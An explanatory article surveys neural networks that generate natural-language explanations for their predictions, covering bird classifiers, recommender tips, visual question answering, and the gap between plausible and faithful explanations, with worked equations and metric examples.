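# Neural Networks That Explain Their Predictions in Sentences: Image Classifiers, Question Answering and Recommender Systems

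## What an explanation sentence is and how one can be judged

An explanation sentence is a sentence that a machine-learning system generates and presents as the reason for its prediction. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to write such sentences after labelling a photograph, answering a question, classifying a text or recommending a product. Today's chatbots also write them when users ask. The predictor is the part of the system that outputs the label, answer or rating, and the explanation generator is the part that writes the sentence, word by word.

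Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that labels a photograph "Kentucky warbler" and gives a reason. The reason starts with "because" and describes "a yellow bird with a black cheek patch" and a black crown. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Rating Regression with Abstractive Tips Generation for Recommendation*, trained a recommender on Amazon and Yelp reviews. For one user and one product, it predicts a rating of 4.64 out of 5 and writes "This is a great product for a great price." That sentence doesn't include "because", but a shopper who sees it next to the rating will read it as the reason for the rating.

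An explanation sentence that cites a bird's cheek patch as the reason for a label can be checked in several ways. One could look for the patch on the bird, ask a bird watcher whether it is a good reason for the label, or examine the network to try to find out whether the patch affected the label. These checks can give different results.

### Plausible, true, faithful

Most later work starts from the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process the model used to reach its prediction. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers seldom said which they were evaluating and sometimes conflated the two. Sentences about a picture or a product must also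 be judged on factual consistency, which is how well the evidence, such as the image or the user's own review, supports what the sentence states.

An invented case shows how far these come apart. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cardinals from photographs that mostly show the bird at a garden feeder, and that its label in fact depends on the feeder. It receives a picture of a male cardinal at a feeder. "This is a cardinal because it has a bright red body" is plausible, since any bird watcher would say it, and it is true of the picture. It is not faithful, because the network would output the same label for a sparrow on the same perch. "This is a cardinal because there is a feeder behind it" is true and names the real cause, and no bird watcher would accept it. Now take a second network, one that does respond to red plumage, and a photograph of a brown female in front of red berries.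 The network's internal feature for a red body reacts to the berries, and the label follows. "Because it has a bright red body" now reports what drove the label, in words that people find natural, but the bird is brown. (A reader with the photograph at hand will of course stop being convinced, so plausibility depends partly on what the reader can check.)

Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. Human raters can't detect the problem, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. Their ratings therefore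 measure plausibility, even when they are asked about faithfulness. For similar reasons, nobody can write faithful explanations for a network to learn from.

Measuring whether explanations help people at a task does not show whether the explanations reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the system because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct output, even though the highlights would never reflect the model's reasoning.

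Researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly, by relying on assumptions. One common assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so very different explanations for two near-identical inputs count against the explanation method. One counter-example is enough to refute a method's faithfulness, but confirming it would require checking a very large number of inputs. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a strict test eventually. They argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and even between single inputs.

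Factual consistency is fairly easy to judge for a photograph, but for a recommendation, researchers first have to decide which facts count. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) compares the explanation with the item. It counts an explanation as hallucinated if any feature in $F_{gen}$, the set of features the explanation mentions, is missing from $F_{item}$, the set of features the item really has. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, compare the explanation with the review that the user wrote. They break the review into single opinions, such as that a sweater's material feels cheap, that it runs true to size, or that the design is cute, and check which statements in the explanation these opinions support. If the sweater has deep pockets but the reviewer never mentioned them, a sentence praising the pockets passes the item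 test and fails the review test. *Beyond Factual Correctness* also has a separate category for explanations that may be true but give the user no reason to buy, because they promote a feature the user isn't interested in.

### Justifying a label and reporting its cause

An explanation sentence can be judged only against the purpose it was meant to serve. Hendricks and colleagues separated introspective explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output, from justifications, which describe why the visible evidence is compatible with that output. For a western grebe, a water bird, the introspective explanation would be that "filter 2 has a high activation", and the justification would be that the bird has red eyes. They chose to generate justifications because people without a detailed knowledge of computer vision can use them. By that standard, their sentences have to be true of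 the picture and characteristic of the species, but they do not have to be faithful to how the model reached its output. Both kinds of sentence use the word "because", and readers cannot tell from the wording which kind they are reading.

In a post-hoc design, the system generates the sentence after making its prediction, so the sentence has no effect on the prediction. Zhang and Chen (2018), in their survey *Explainable Recommendation*, liken this to people who decide first and look for supporting reasons afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg note that when such a generator learns from human-written explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

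A multi-task model instead learns both jobs at once, with shared parameters, by minimising a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \lambda_{p}\,L_{prediction} + \lambda_{e}\,L_{explanation}$$

Here $L_{prediction}$ measures how far the label or rating is from the correct one, $L_{explanation}$ measures how badly the model predicts a human-written sentence, and the weights $\lambda$ set their relative importance. Neither term compares the sentence with the computation behind the prediction, so the formula does not ensure that the sentence draws on whatever produced the prediction, even though the same internal vectors feed both outputs. A model could lower the first error by detecting feeders and the second by writing about red bodies. Experiments are needed to show whether real models do this.

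### Explanations before neural generation

Some programs explained themselves faithfully in English long before this. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections, stored its knowledge as if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program put these rules into words. Each rule was built from a library of 60 elements, and each element had an English template with blanks. When MYCIN asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was working on. The organism's gram stain, shape and oxygen requirement were already established. Under the rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae. The text was a translation of the rule the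 program was running, so it could hardly differ from that rule.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) showed a weakness in explanations translated from a program's code, using a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. From the translation, a physician could learn that the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 when the level of calcium in the blood was above 10. The translation could not give the medical reason, which is that excess calcium makes the heart more prone to the disturbances that digitalis can also cause. The programmer had known this, but the program could run without it. A programmer could add the reason as prewritten text, but if somebody later changed the code and not the text, the program would give a reason for something it no longer did. Swartout instead had a second program write the first and record the medical facts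 it used to do so. Neural networks offer no such record, and a generator trained on human sentences is in some respects closer to the prewritten text than to MYCIN.

Recommender systems used a simpler method, a fixed sentence with a slot for a product feature. Zhang and Chen give the standard example: "You might be interested in *feature*, on which this product performs well." An algorithm picks the feature for each user. A matching template, ending in "performs poorly", warns the user against a product. In *Explainable Recommendation via Multi-Task Learning in Opinionated Text Data*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) objected that such sentences are generic. A user may like a phone's screen because it is large and sharp, but the template can only name the screen.

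### How a network writes the sentence

A neural generator has no slots. It produces one word at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, and the usual device for this between 2016 and 2019 was a recurrent decoder. The decoder keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, as its running summary of the sentence so far. At each step it reads the latest word, in the form of a learned vector $x_t$, and updates the summary. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the update is

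$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_g), \qquad h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot g_t$$

where the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. The vectors $r_t$ and $z_t$ act as gates. Where $z_t$ is close to 1 the old summary survives, and where it is close to 0 the new candidate $g_t$ replaces it; $r_t$ controls how much of the past enters the candidate. The older long short-term memory network, or LSTM, does much the same with an additional memory vector and more parameters. A final layer converts $h_t$ into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the process repeats until the decoder outputs a marker that ends the sentence.

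To tie the sentence to a particular bird or product, the model also needs a conditioning vector $c$, which represents what the sentence should be about. Hendricks and colleagues supply image features and the predicted species at every step. Li and colleagues set the initial state $h_0$ from vectors for the user and the item, the predicted rating, and a vector trained on review texts.

Training requires reference sentences, which are the human-written sentences that the generator learns to imitate. The decoder reads the first words of a reference sentence and has to predict the next one, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the negative log-likelihood:

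$$L_{explanation} = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, c)$$

If the next word in the reference is "red" and the decoder gave "red" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05, it adds 3.0. Training therefore rewards the decoder for writing what a person wrote about this bird or this restaurant, and no part of the loss measures what caused the prediction.

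A trained decoder that always picks the most likely next word can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose the first word is "a" with probability 0.6 or "bright" with probability 0.4, the most likely word after "a" has probability 0.3, and "red" follows "bright" with probability 0.9. Choosing word by word starts with "a" and produces a pair with probability 0.18, although "bright red" has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished sentences at once. With a beam width of four, it extends each sentence with its four most likely next words, ranks the sixteen results by total probability and keeps the best four. Li and colleagues used this width, with a limit of 20 words, after finding that widths of three to five worked best on two of their validation sets. Beam search favours short sentences because each added word multiplies the total probability by a number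 below one, so they corrected for length in the ranking.

### Predicting and scoring a rating

The vectors for users and items come from an older idea. Latent factors are lists of numbers, one list for each user and one for each item, that a recommender learns from past ratings. In the classic version the predicted rating is their inner product plus corrections:

$$\hat{r} = u^{T}v + b_u + b_v + b$$

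If a user has factors (1.2, 0.5) and an item has factors (0.8, −0.4), their inner product is 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the average rating $b$ is 3.6, this user rates 0.1 above average and this item is rated 0.2 below it, the predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.76 = 4.26. Nobody chose what the first or second factor stands for, and as Zhang and Chen point out, the factors have no intuitive meaning. An introspective explanation would have to be something like "because your first factor is 1.2", which would help a shopper about as little as a mention of filter 2 would help a bird watcher. This is a large part of why researchers turned to generated sentences for recommenders.

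Ratings themselves are easy to score, usually by the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Squaring gives large misses more weight. For example, gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars have a plain average of 1.0 but an RMSE of 1.22.

### Scoring a sentence by its overlap

Sentences are harder, and for years most researchers relied on overlap metrics, which count the words or phrases that a generated sentence shares with a reference sentence. Suppose the reference for a cardinal is "this bird has a bright red body and a black face", and the generator writes "this bird has a bright blue body and a black face". Ten of the eleven words match, so ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 91%. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and the wrong colour spoils two of the ten pairs, so it is 80%. BLEU, in its common form,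 takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching sequences of one to four words (10 of 11, 8 of 10, 6 of 9 and 4 of 8), which is 70%. All three scores are high, although the sentence describes a different bird. The sentence "a scarlet bird whose mask is dark" is correct, but it shares only "a" and "bird" with the reference, and no pairs, so it scores 18% on ROUGE-1 (2 of the reference's 11 words) and zero on ROUGE-2.

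Two other metrics reduce the problem. METEOR also matches synonyms, so it can give credit for "scarlet". CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset, so a mistake about a distinctive marking lowers the score more than a mistake in "this bird has". Both still measure similarity to what some person happened to write, so they are at best a rough measure of plausibility and an unreliable measure of truth.

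Word overlap between a generated explanation and a human-written one does not measure faithfulness. *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) illustrates this with a five-star review that reads "I love this hotel because it has great service". A model predicts the five stars correctly and writes the same sentence with "cookies" in place of "service". Eight of the nine words match, but the stated reason is different. Even if the guest had written "cookies", the match would not be evidence that cookies influenced the predicted rating.

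## 2016–2018: The first neural explanations, written for pictures of birds

When Hendricks and colleagues built their bird explainer, recurrent networks could already caption photographs fluently, but a caption only has to be true of the picture. A caption describing a large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back could fit either a western grebe or a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species, on the other hand, may list a marking that the photograph doesn't show. Hendricks and colleagues wanted sentences that name markings that are visible in the picture and set the species apart, such as the grebe's red eye.

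### Training on descriptions

Hendricks and colleagues worked with Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species. The reference sentences came from Reed, Akata and colleagues, who had collected them for *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (2016). Crowd workers wrote at least ten words about each bird, using a diagram that labelled its parts. They were asked to describe only the bird's appearance, not the background or the bird's behaviour, and to leave out the species name even if they knew it. Hendricks and colleagues report five sentences per photograph, while Reed and colleagues report ten.

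None of these workers was explaining a classification, and only some mentioned the marking that identifies the species. Not everyone who described a bronzed cowbird, for example, mentioned its striking red eyes. The network therefore had to learn from plain descriptions which markings count as reasons. Researchers who turned to questions about images soon criticised descriptions as poor training data for explanations.

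### From photograph to sentence

The predictor was an existing bird classifier that was 84% accurate on CUB. Its second-to-last layer turns a photograph into 8,192 numbers, from which the last layer computes the label. Hendricks and colleagues also gave these numbers to the explanation generator as its image features.

The generator consists of two stacked LSTMs. At each step, the lower LSTM reads the previous word, and the upper LSTM combines the lower one's output with the image features and a vector for the predicted species. The system then samples the next word from the resulting probabilities.

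To create the species vectors, Hendricks and colleagues first trained a captioning network without species labels, ran it over the training sentences, and averaged its hidden states for each species. The vector for "cardinal" therefore summarizes how people describe cardinals. They expected knowing the species to help when the image features are ambiguous, for example in deciding whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow.

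The generator takes the label as an input, so its sentence is post-hoc and cannot change the prediction. The classifier finished training before the generator's training began, although the abstract describes a model that predicts and explains "jointly".

### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

Part of the training is ordinary next-word prediction, with the photograph $I$ and its species $C$ as the conditioning. Averaged over a batch of $N$ reference sentences, this gives the relevance loss

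$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{i,t}\mid w_{i,1},\ldots,w_{i,t-1}, I_i, C_i)$$

Hendricks and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but minimising it in that form would make the reference sentences less likely. The loss gives no extra weight to a detail such as the cowbird's red eye. "Black" and "pointy beak" are common in the reference sentences, so a generator can achieve a low loss by repeating them.

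To favour distinctive sentences, Hendricks and colleagues trained a single-layer LSTM to predict a bird's species from a written description alone, without the photograph. It was right for 22% of human-written descriptions not used in training, compared with the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 species. Some descriptions, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", fit too many species to identify the bird reliably. A distinctive detail could make the prediction nearly certain, as when the classifier gave the red-winged blackbird a probability of 0.99 based on a sentence that mentioned "a small red and yellow portion in its wing".

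During the generator's training, the system samples a whole sentence $\tilde{w}$ and hands it to the sentence classifier, whose own parameters stay fixed. The reward is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct species:

$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

The complete objective, which training minimises, combines the relevance loss with the expected reward:

$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

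The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. The difficulty is that gradient descent needs to know how the reward changes when the generator's parameters $W$ change slightly. A sampled sentence is a list of discrete words, so there is no derivative to pass back through it, and the expectation covers far too many possible sentences to compute directly. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from reinforcement learning, avoids both problems. Writing the expectation as a sum, and using $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$,

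$$\nabla_W \mathbb{E}[R_D] = \sum_{\tilde{w}} R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W p(\tilde{w}) = \sum_{\tilde{w}} p(\tilde{w})\,R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The last expression is also an expectation over sentences, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. For each sample, training multiplies the gradient of the sentence's log-probability by the reward and by $\lambda$, and subtracts the product from the gradient of the relevance loss. The generator thus learns from its own sentences as if they were reference sentences, each weighted by its reward.

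Suppose the generator can write only two sentences about a bronzed cowbird, A, which mentions the red eye, and B, which mentions the pointed beak. One parameter $\theta$ sets their probabilities through $p(A) = \sigma(\theta)$, and $p(A)$ starts at 0.2. The gradients are $\nabla \log p(A) = 1 - p(A) = 0.8$ and $\nabla \log p(B) = -p(A) = -0.2$. The reward is the probability the sentence classifier gives "bronzed cowbird" after reading the sentence, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If training samples each sentence once, A contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and B contributes 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, for an average of 0.35. Adding this to $\theta$ moves it from −1.39 to −1.04, which raises the probability of mentioning the red eye from 0.20 to 0.26. Two samples give only a rough estimate. Over many samples, B appears four times as often as A, and the average approaches 0.2 × 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.128, the exact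 gradient of the expected reward.

The reward does not depend on the photograph or the bird classifier. If a leaf hides a cowbird's eye, "red eye" still receives the full reward of 0.9. Only the relevance loss and the image features push the generator to describe what is visible.

### What the reward and the label contributed

Hendricks and colleagues compared five variants of the generator. They used METEOR and CIDEr to measure how much each generated sentence overlapped with the reference sentences for the same photograph. For class rank, they scored each generated sentence against each of the 200 species' pooled reference sentences and recorded where the correct species ranked. They also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank the five sentences for each of 91 photographs. In both rankings, 1 is best.

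| Variant | Inputs | Reward in training | METEOR | CIDEr | Class rank | Bird watchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | label | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | image | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | image, label | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | image | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Explanation (full) | image, label | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

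The full model has the best result in every column. Most of its advantage in overlap scores comes from the reward, which adds about ten CIDEr points without the label and twelve with it. The bird watchers, however, ranked all three variants that receive the label above the two that do not. They ranked the variant with the reward but no label last, although it beats the definition model on METEOR and CIDEr. The differences in mean rank are small, with values from 2.78 to 3.22 around the average of 3 that five ranks always have.

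The definition model doesn't use the photograph. It generates one sentence per species and repeats it for every picture of that species, yet the bird watchers ranked it second. In the conference version of the paper, Hendricks and colleagues also trained a definition model with the reward. It scored 28.6 on METEOR and 51.7 on CIDEr, above the explanation-label model, which does use the picture. A high overlap score on this dataset therefore mostly indicates that the generator has learned how people describe the species.

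In some hand-picked examples, the full model's explanations do reflect the individual photograph. One example compares two downy woodpeckers, only one of which has a visible red spot on its head. The definition model's explanations mention the spot for both birds, while the full model's mention it only for the bird that shows it.

The full model looks best when judged by the sentence classifier, which identified the species from 59.13% of its sentences, against 22.32% for the description model. But the full model had been trained to write sentences that this classifier could identify, so Hendricks and colleagues called the metric unfair. The generator also receives the label, so it can make the species recognisable by writing the stock phrases that go with it. A test with people found a much smaller benefit. Five crowd workers read each sentence and chose which of two photographs it belonged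 to, and the sentence succeeded if at least four chose correctly. Over 200 photographs, explanations succeeded 56% of the time and plain descriptions 52%, a difference of eight photographs.

Part of the trouble may be that a marking is distinctive only in comparison with something. The reward compares a species with the other 199 together, so a long beak is a good reason for "hummingbird" until the alternative is another hummingbird. Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, dealt with this by naming the rival species when the sentence is generated. Their method scores each possible next word $s$ by

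$$\log p(s\mid \text{target}) - (1-\lambda)\log p(s\mid \text{rival})$$

where both probabilities come from the same captioning network, given the same photograph and the words so far, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the rival counts. Take a black-throated blue warbler against a black-and-white warbler, with $\lambda = 0.5$. If "white" has a probability of 0.6 under both labels, it scores −0.26. If "blue" has a probability of 0.3 for the target and 0.02 for the rival, it scores 0.75 and wins, although it was the less likely word for the target.

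Vedantam and colleagues asked workers to describe a bird in a way that would distinguish it from six pictured birds of the rival species. Measured against these descriptions with a version of CIDEr, their ordinary captioner scored 12.3, and the same captioner scored 18.4 when it took the rival species into account. Applying the method to Hendricks and colleagues' model raised its score from 20.36 to 21.52, a smaller gain, presumably because its reward had already trained it to mention many distinctive markings. A variant given both species names but no photograph scored 16.1, well above the ordinary captioner, which was given the photograph. Much of the overlap score therefore depends on information about the species, even for sentences written as justifications.

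### Where the words come from

Hendricks and colleagues supply the word "because" themselves, in a fixed opening that names the predicted class, and then append the fragment that the network generated. In "This is a Kentucky warbler because this is a yellow bird with a black ...", the network wrote only the words after "because". They put the same opening before the output of all five variants they compared, including a description model that never received the label. That model's output appears as "This is a Bronzed Cowbird because this bird is nearly all black with a ...". The opening makes any description that follows it read as a reason.

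An early version of the paper contains a small experiment on what determines the fragment. Hendricks and colleagues took three photographs and ran the generator on each one three times, with the correct label and with the two others. The generator mentioned the following features:

| Photograph | Label "Baltimore oriole" | Label "cliff swallow" | Label "painted bunting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore oriole | black head, orange body, black wings and tail | black crown, black throat, white belly | red belly, green head, yellow throat |
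| Cliff swallow | black head, small beak | black crown, brown wing, white breast | red belly, blue head |
| Painted bunting | orange bird, black head, small orange beak | black bird, red throat, white belly | red belly, green head, yellow throat |

The generator describes the same photograph with different colours when the label changes. It leaves out the oriole's orange body when the label is "cliff swallow", and it gives the swallow a red belly and a blue head when the label is "painted bunting". This fits the way the species vector was built, since it summarises how people describe a species, and descriptions of painted buntings will be full of colour words. The photograph also has some influence. With the label "Baltimore oriole", the generator mentions orange for the photographs of the oriole and the colourful bunting, but not for the swallow.

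Given the oriole's photograph with the bunting label, the generator wrote "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat", exactly what it wrote for the bunting's own photograph. Hendricks and colleagues thought the oriole's picture also influenced the sentence, because red and yellow are close to the bird's real yellow-orange, but this is doubtful because the label alone may account for the wording. The experiment shows that a label can override the picture, but three photographs are too few to tell how often this happens.

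"This is a painted bunting because it has a red belly" suggests that the belly led to the label, but the experiment shows that in the swallow's case the label led to the mention of the belly. Finding out what led to a label requires changing the picture and seeing how the classifier responds. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019), in *FLEX*, did this for one photograph of a cardinal, using the same type of bird classifier. Its confidence in "cardinal" fell from 0.96 to 0.77 when they covered the black cheek patch, which people use to recognise the bird, and to 0.67 when they covered the crown. A sentence about the cheek patch would therefore have named a feature that mattered to the label, but the crown mattered more.

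The conference version replaces the label swap with cases that the classifier got wrong. When the classifier labelled a Laysan albatross a "cactus wren", the generator wrote "this is a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". For another albatross, which the classifier labelled correctly, it mentioned a white head and a long hooked bill. Hendricks and colleagues observed that the sentences for wrong labels often mention features that the picture shares with the wrong species. Such a sentence may well be true of the photograph, and it makes the wrong label sound reasonable. They had hoped that explanations would help people understand a network's errors, but a reader who doesn't know what an albatross looks like can't tell from this sentence that the label is wrong.

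### Feeding the classifier's activations to the generator

Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, tried to make the sentence reflect the classifier's own reasoning. He assumed that a network's reasoning is contained in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a label. He started from the same 8,192 image features and trained a small new classifier on them, with up to three hidden layers. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the generator receives the concatenated vector

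$$r(x) = [f_1, f_2, f_3]$$

where $f_1$ is the input $x$, $f_2$ the activations of the hidden layer and $f_3$ the probabilities for the 200 species. Barratt trained the classifier first and the generator afterwards. He blocked the generator's gradient at $r(x)$, so that learning to write sentences could not alter the classifier and cost it accuracy.

The version with two hidden layers reached a METEOR score of 37.9, which Barratt compared with the 29.2 of Hendricks and colleagues. Access to activations explains only part of this difference. Barratt's plain captioner, which receives only the 8,192 features, already scored 32.2. The description model of Hendricks and colleagues has almost the same design but scored 27.7, so some of the gap must come from the training or the scoring. When Barratt's generator received only the species probabilities, it scored 35.0. Adding the image features and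 the activations of two hidden layers raised this by 2.9 points. With three hidden layers the score fell to 31.7, below the plain captioner's. Barratt attributed this drop to overfitting. The best-scoring version also classified slightly less accurately than the captioner's classifier, at 79% against 81.3%.

Barratt took the improvement over captioning as substantial evidence that the activations contain the reasoning behind the classification. In some sense they must, since the network computes the label from them, but the generated sentence may still leave that reasoning out. In the invented network that recognises cardinals by the garden feeder, one hidden unit might respond to feeders and have a large weight for "cardinal", while another responds to red plumage and has a weight of zero. Reed and colleagues had told their workers to leave out the background, so the reference sentences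 mention plumage and not feeders. A generator trained on those sentences will use the plumage unit and not the feeder unit. Access to the activations will improve its sentence, but the sentence will still give the wrong cause for the classification.

The generator also doesn't have to use the hidden layers, because $r(x)$ includes the original image features. Barratt's examples suggest that the hidden layers sometimes add little. For a tree sparrow, the plain captioner, the version that receives only probabilities and the version with three hidden layers all wrote "this bird has a brown crown, brown primaries, and a brown belly". The generator of Hendricks and colleagues already had a form of access to the bird classifier's hidden layers, since its image features were the activations of the second-to-last layer.

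An introspective explanation must link the words in the sentence to the activations that drive the label. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) made this link by composing the sentence from descriptions of the most influential neurons. They could then switch off those neurons to see whether the label changed.

### Checking the sentence against the picture

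The other response addressed false sentences without changing the classifier. Wickramanayake and colleagues show that the 2016 model mentioned "black streaks on its crown" for two photographs of Le Conte's sparrow in different poses, although the streaks are visible in only one. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) traced such errors to features that are common within a species, which a generator can learn to cite regardless of the image.

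Hendricks and colleagues addressed this by generating many sentences and picking the one that fits the picture best. The 2016 model first samples 100 candidate sentences for a photograph. Grammatical rules then extract attribute phrases, such as "red beak" or "black face", from each candidate. For every phrase, an existing grounding model finds the best-matching region of the photograph and returns a box around it and a score. The grounding model was trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of general photographs with labelled regions, rather than on birds specifically.

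The scores are hard to compare with each other. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. This is the reason for the phrase-critic, a further network that reads each phrase together with its region and score, and outputs a single number for how well the whole sentence fits the image. To train it, Hendricks and colleagues paired human descriptions with false versions that they made automatically by changing a colour, a size or a body part. "Red head" might become "black head", and "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". With $S_p$ as the score of the true sentence and $S_n$ as the score of the false one, the loss is

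$$L_{rank} = \max(0,\ S_n - S_p + 1)$$

The loss is zero only if the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the false one. If the true sentence scores 1.4 and the false one 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart. Sentences from unrelated photographs worked less well as negative examples because they were often either too obviously wrong or happened to be right.

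The system also checks fluency before making its final choice, because the sentence with the highest relevance score can be one that mentions the same long neck twice. It discards every candidate whose log-probability under the generator is −5 or lower, then selects the remaining candidate with the highest critic score. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the method, lists scored candidates for a Brewer's blackbird. The winner, at 1.46, was "this is a black bird with a white eye and long pointy black beak", which includes the marking that best separates the species from other black birds. A candidate about a shiny blue bird with a yellow eye came last, at −2.88.

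In the main evaluation, crowd workers looked at 2,000 test photographs and judged, by majority vote of three, whether each attribute phrase was visible. The baseline picked the most fluent candidate without checking it against the image. The phrase-critic raised the share of correct phrases only from 76.64% to 77.96%. The share of sentences in which every phrase was correct rose much more, from 52.10% to 61.97% in the results table (the text of the paper gives 51.49% and 59.67%). Hendricks and colleagues suggest that this is because the critic learned to compare whole sentences. Another possible explanation is that the critic tends to select sentences with fewer phrases, which leaves fewer chances for error. Ranking by the grounding model's average score, without the critic, made 49.85% of sentences entirely correct, slightly fewer than with the baseline.

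Even with the critic, nearly four in ten sentences contain at least one attribute that the workers did not find in the picture. Some errors come from the grounding step. For example, the system described a red beak on a bird that had a black beak and was holding a red fruit. A box drawn around each attribute can help a reader notice such a mistake. Workers who compared explanations with and without boxes found the version with boxes more informative in 41.9% of cases and the two equally informative in 49.3%.

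The critic improves factual consistency but not faithfulness, because it compares the sentence with the photograph without using the classifier. The same is true when Hendricks and colleagues use it to explain why a bird does not belong to another species. The system takes the attributes from an explanation for a similar-looking bird of that species, finds the one that scores lowest in the original photograph, and negates it. For example, a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it does not have black wings. This is a sensible way to distinguish the two species, but the procedure does not test whether the classifier would have answered "scarlet tanager" if the wings had been black.

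## 2016–2018: Explaining answers to questions about images

The bird generators learned from descriptions that people hadn't written as reasons. This is a bigger problem in visual question answering (VQA), where a system gives a short answer to a question about a photograph, because one photograph can have several questions and a single description won't contain the reason for every answer. For example, the caption for one picture mentions "biker police riding their bikes in formation". The correct answer to the question "Can these people arrest someone?" is "yes", and one person gave the reason "they are Vancouver police". In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected tens of thousands of such reasons and trained a network to write its own.

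### What people wrote after "because"

For the dataset VQA-X, annotators saw a photograph, a question and the correct answer, and were asked to write a clause that could follow the word "because". Park and colleagues describe this instruction in *Attentive Explanations*, the December 2016 version of the same work. For ACT-X, a dataset of people doing 397 different activities, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the correct activity filled in. They had to write at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. For example, an existing description of a juggler mentions a man in a pink shirt near a ball, whereas the explanation says that he is holding two balls and another two are in the air.

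VQA-X contains 32,886 question-answer pairs and 41,817 explanations, which average about nine words. ACT-X contains 18,030 photographs, each with three explanations that average 14 words.

Hendricks and colleagues had added "because" to the start of finished descriptions, whereas here annotators used the word as a guide to what kind of sentence to write. They received the correct answer and argued for it, so the reference sentences are justifications, not reports of how the annotators, let alone a network, reached an answer. The network also never learns from a sentence that defends a wrong answer.

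Park and colleagues avoided questions such as "What color is the banana?", because there is little to explain about why a banana is yellow. To choose questions, they used existing estimates of how old a person must be to answer each one, and found that questions for ages nine and up were generally interesting to explain. Even so, someone who knows the answer could guess many of the resulting explanations without seeing the picture. In *e-ViL*, a later comparison of such systems, Kayser and colleagues (2021) give the example of a woman who is surfing "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard".

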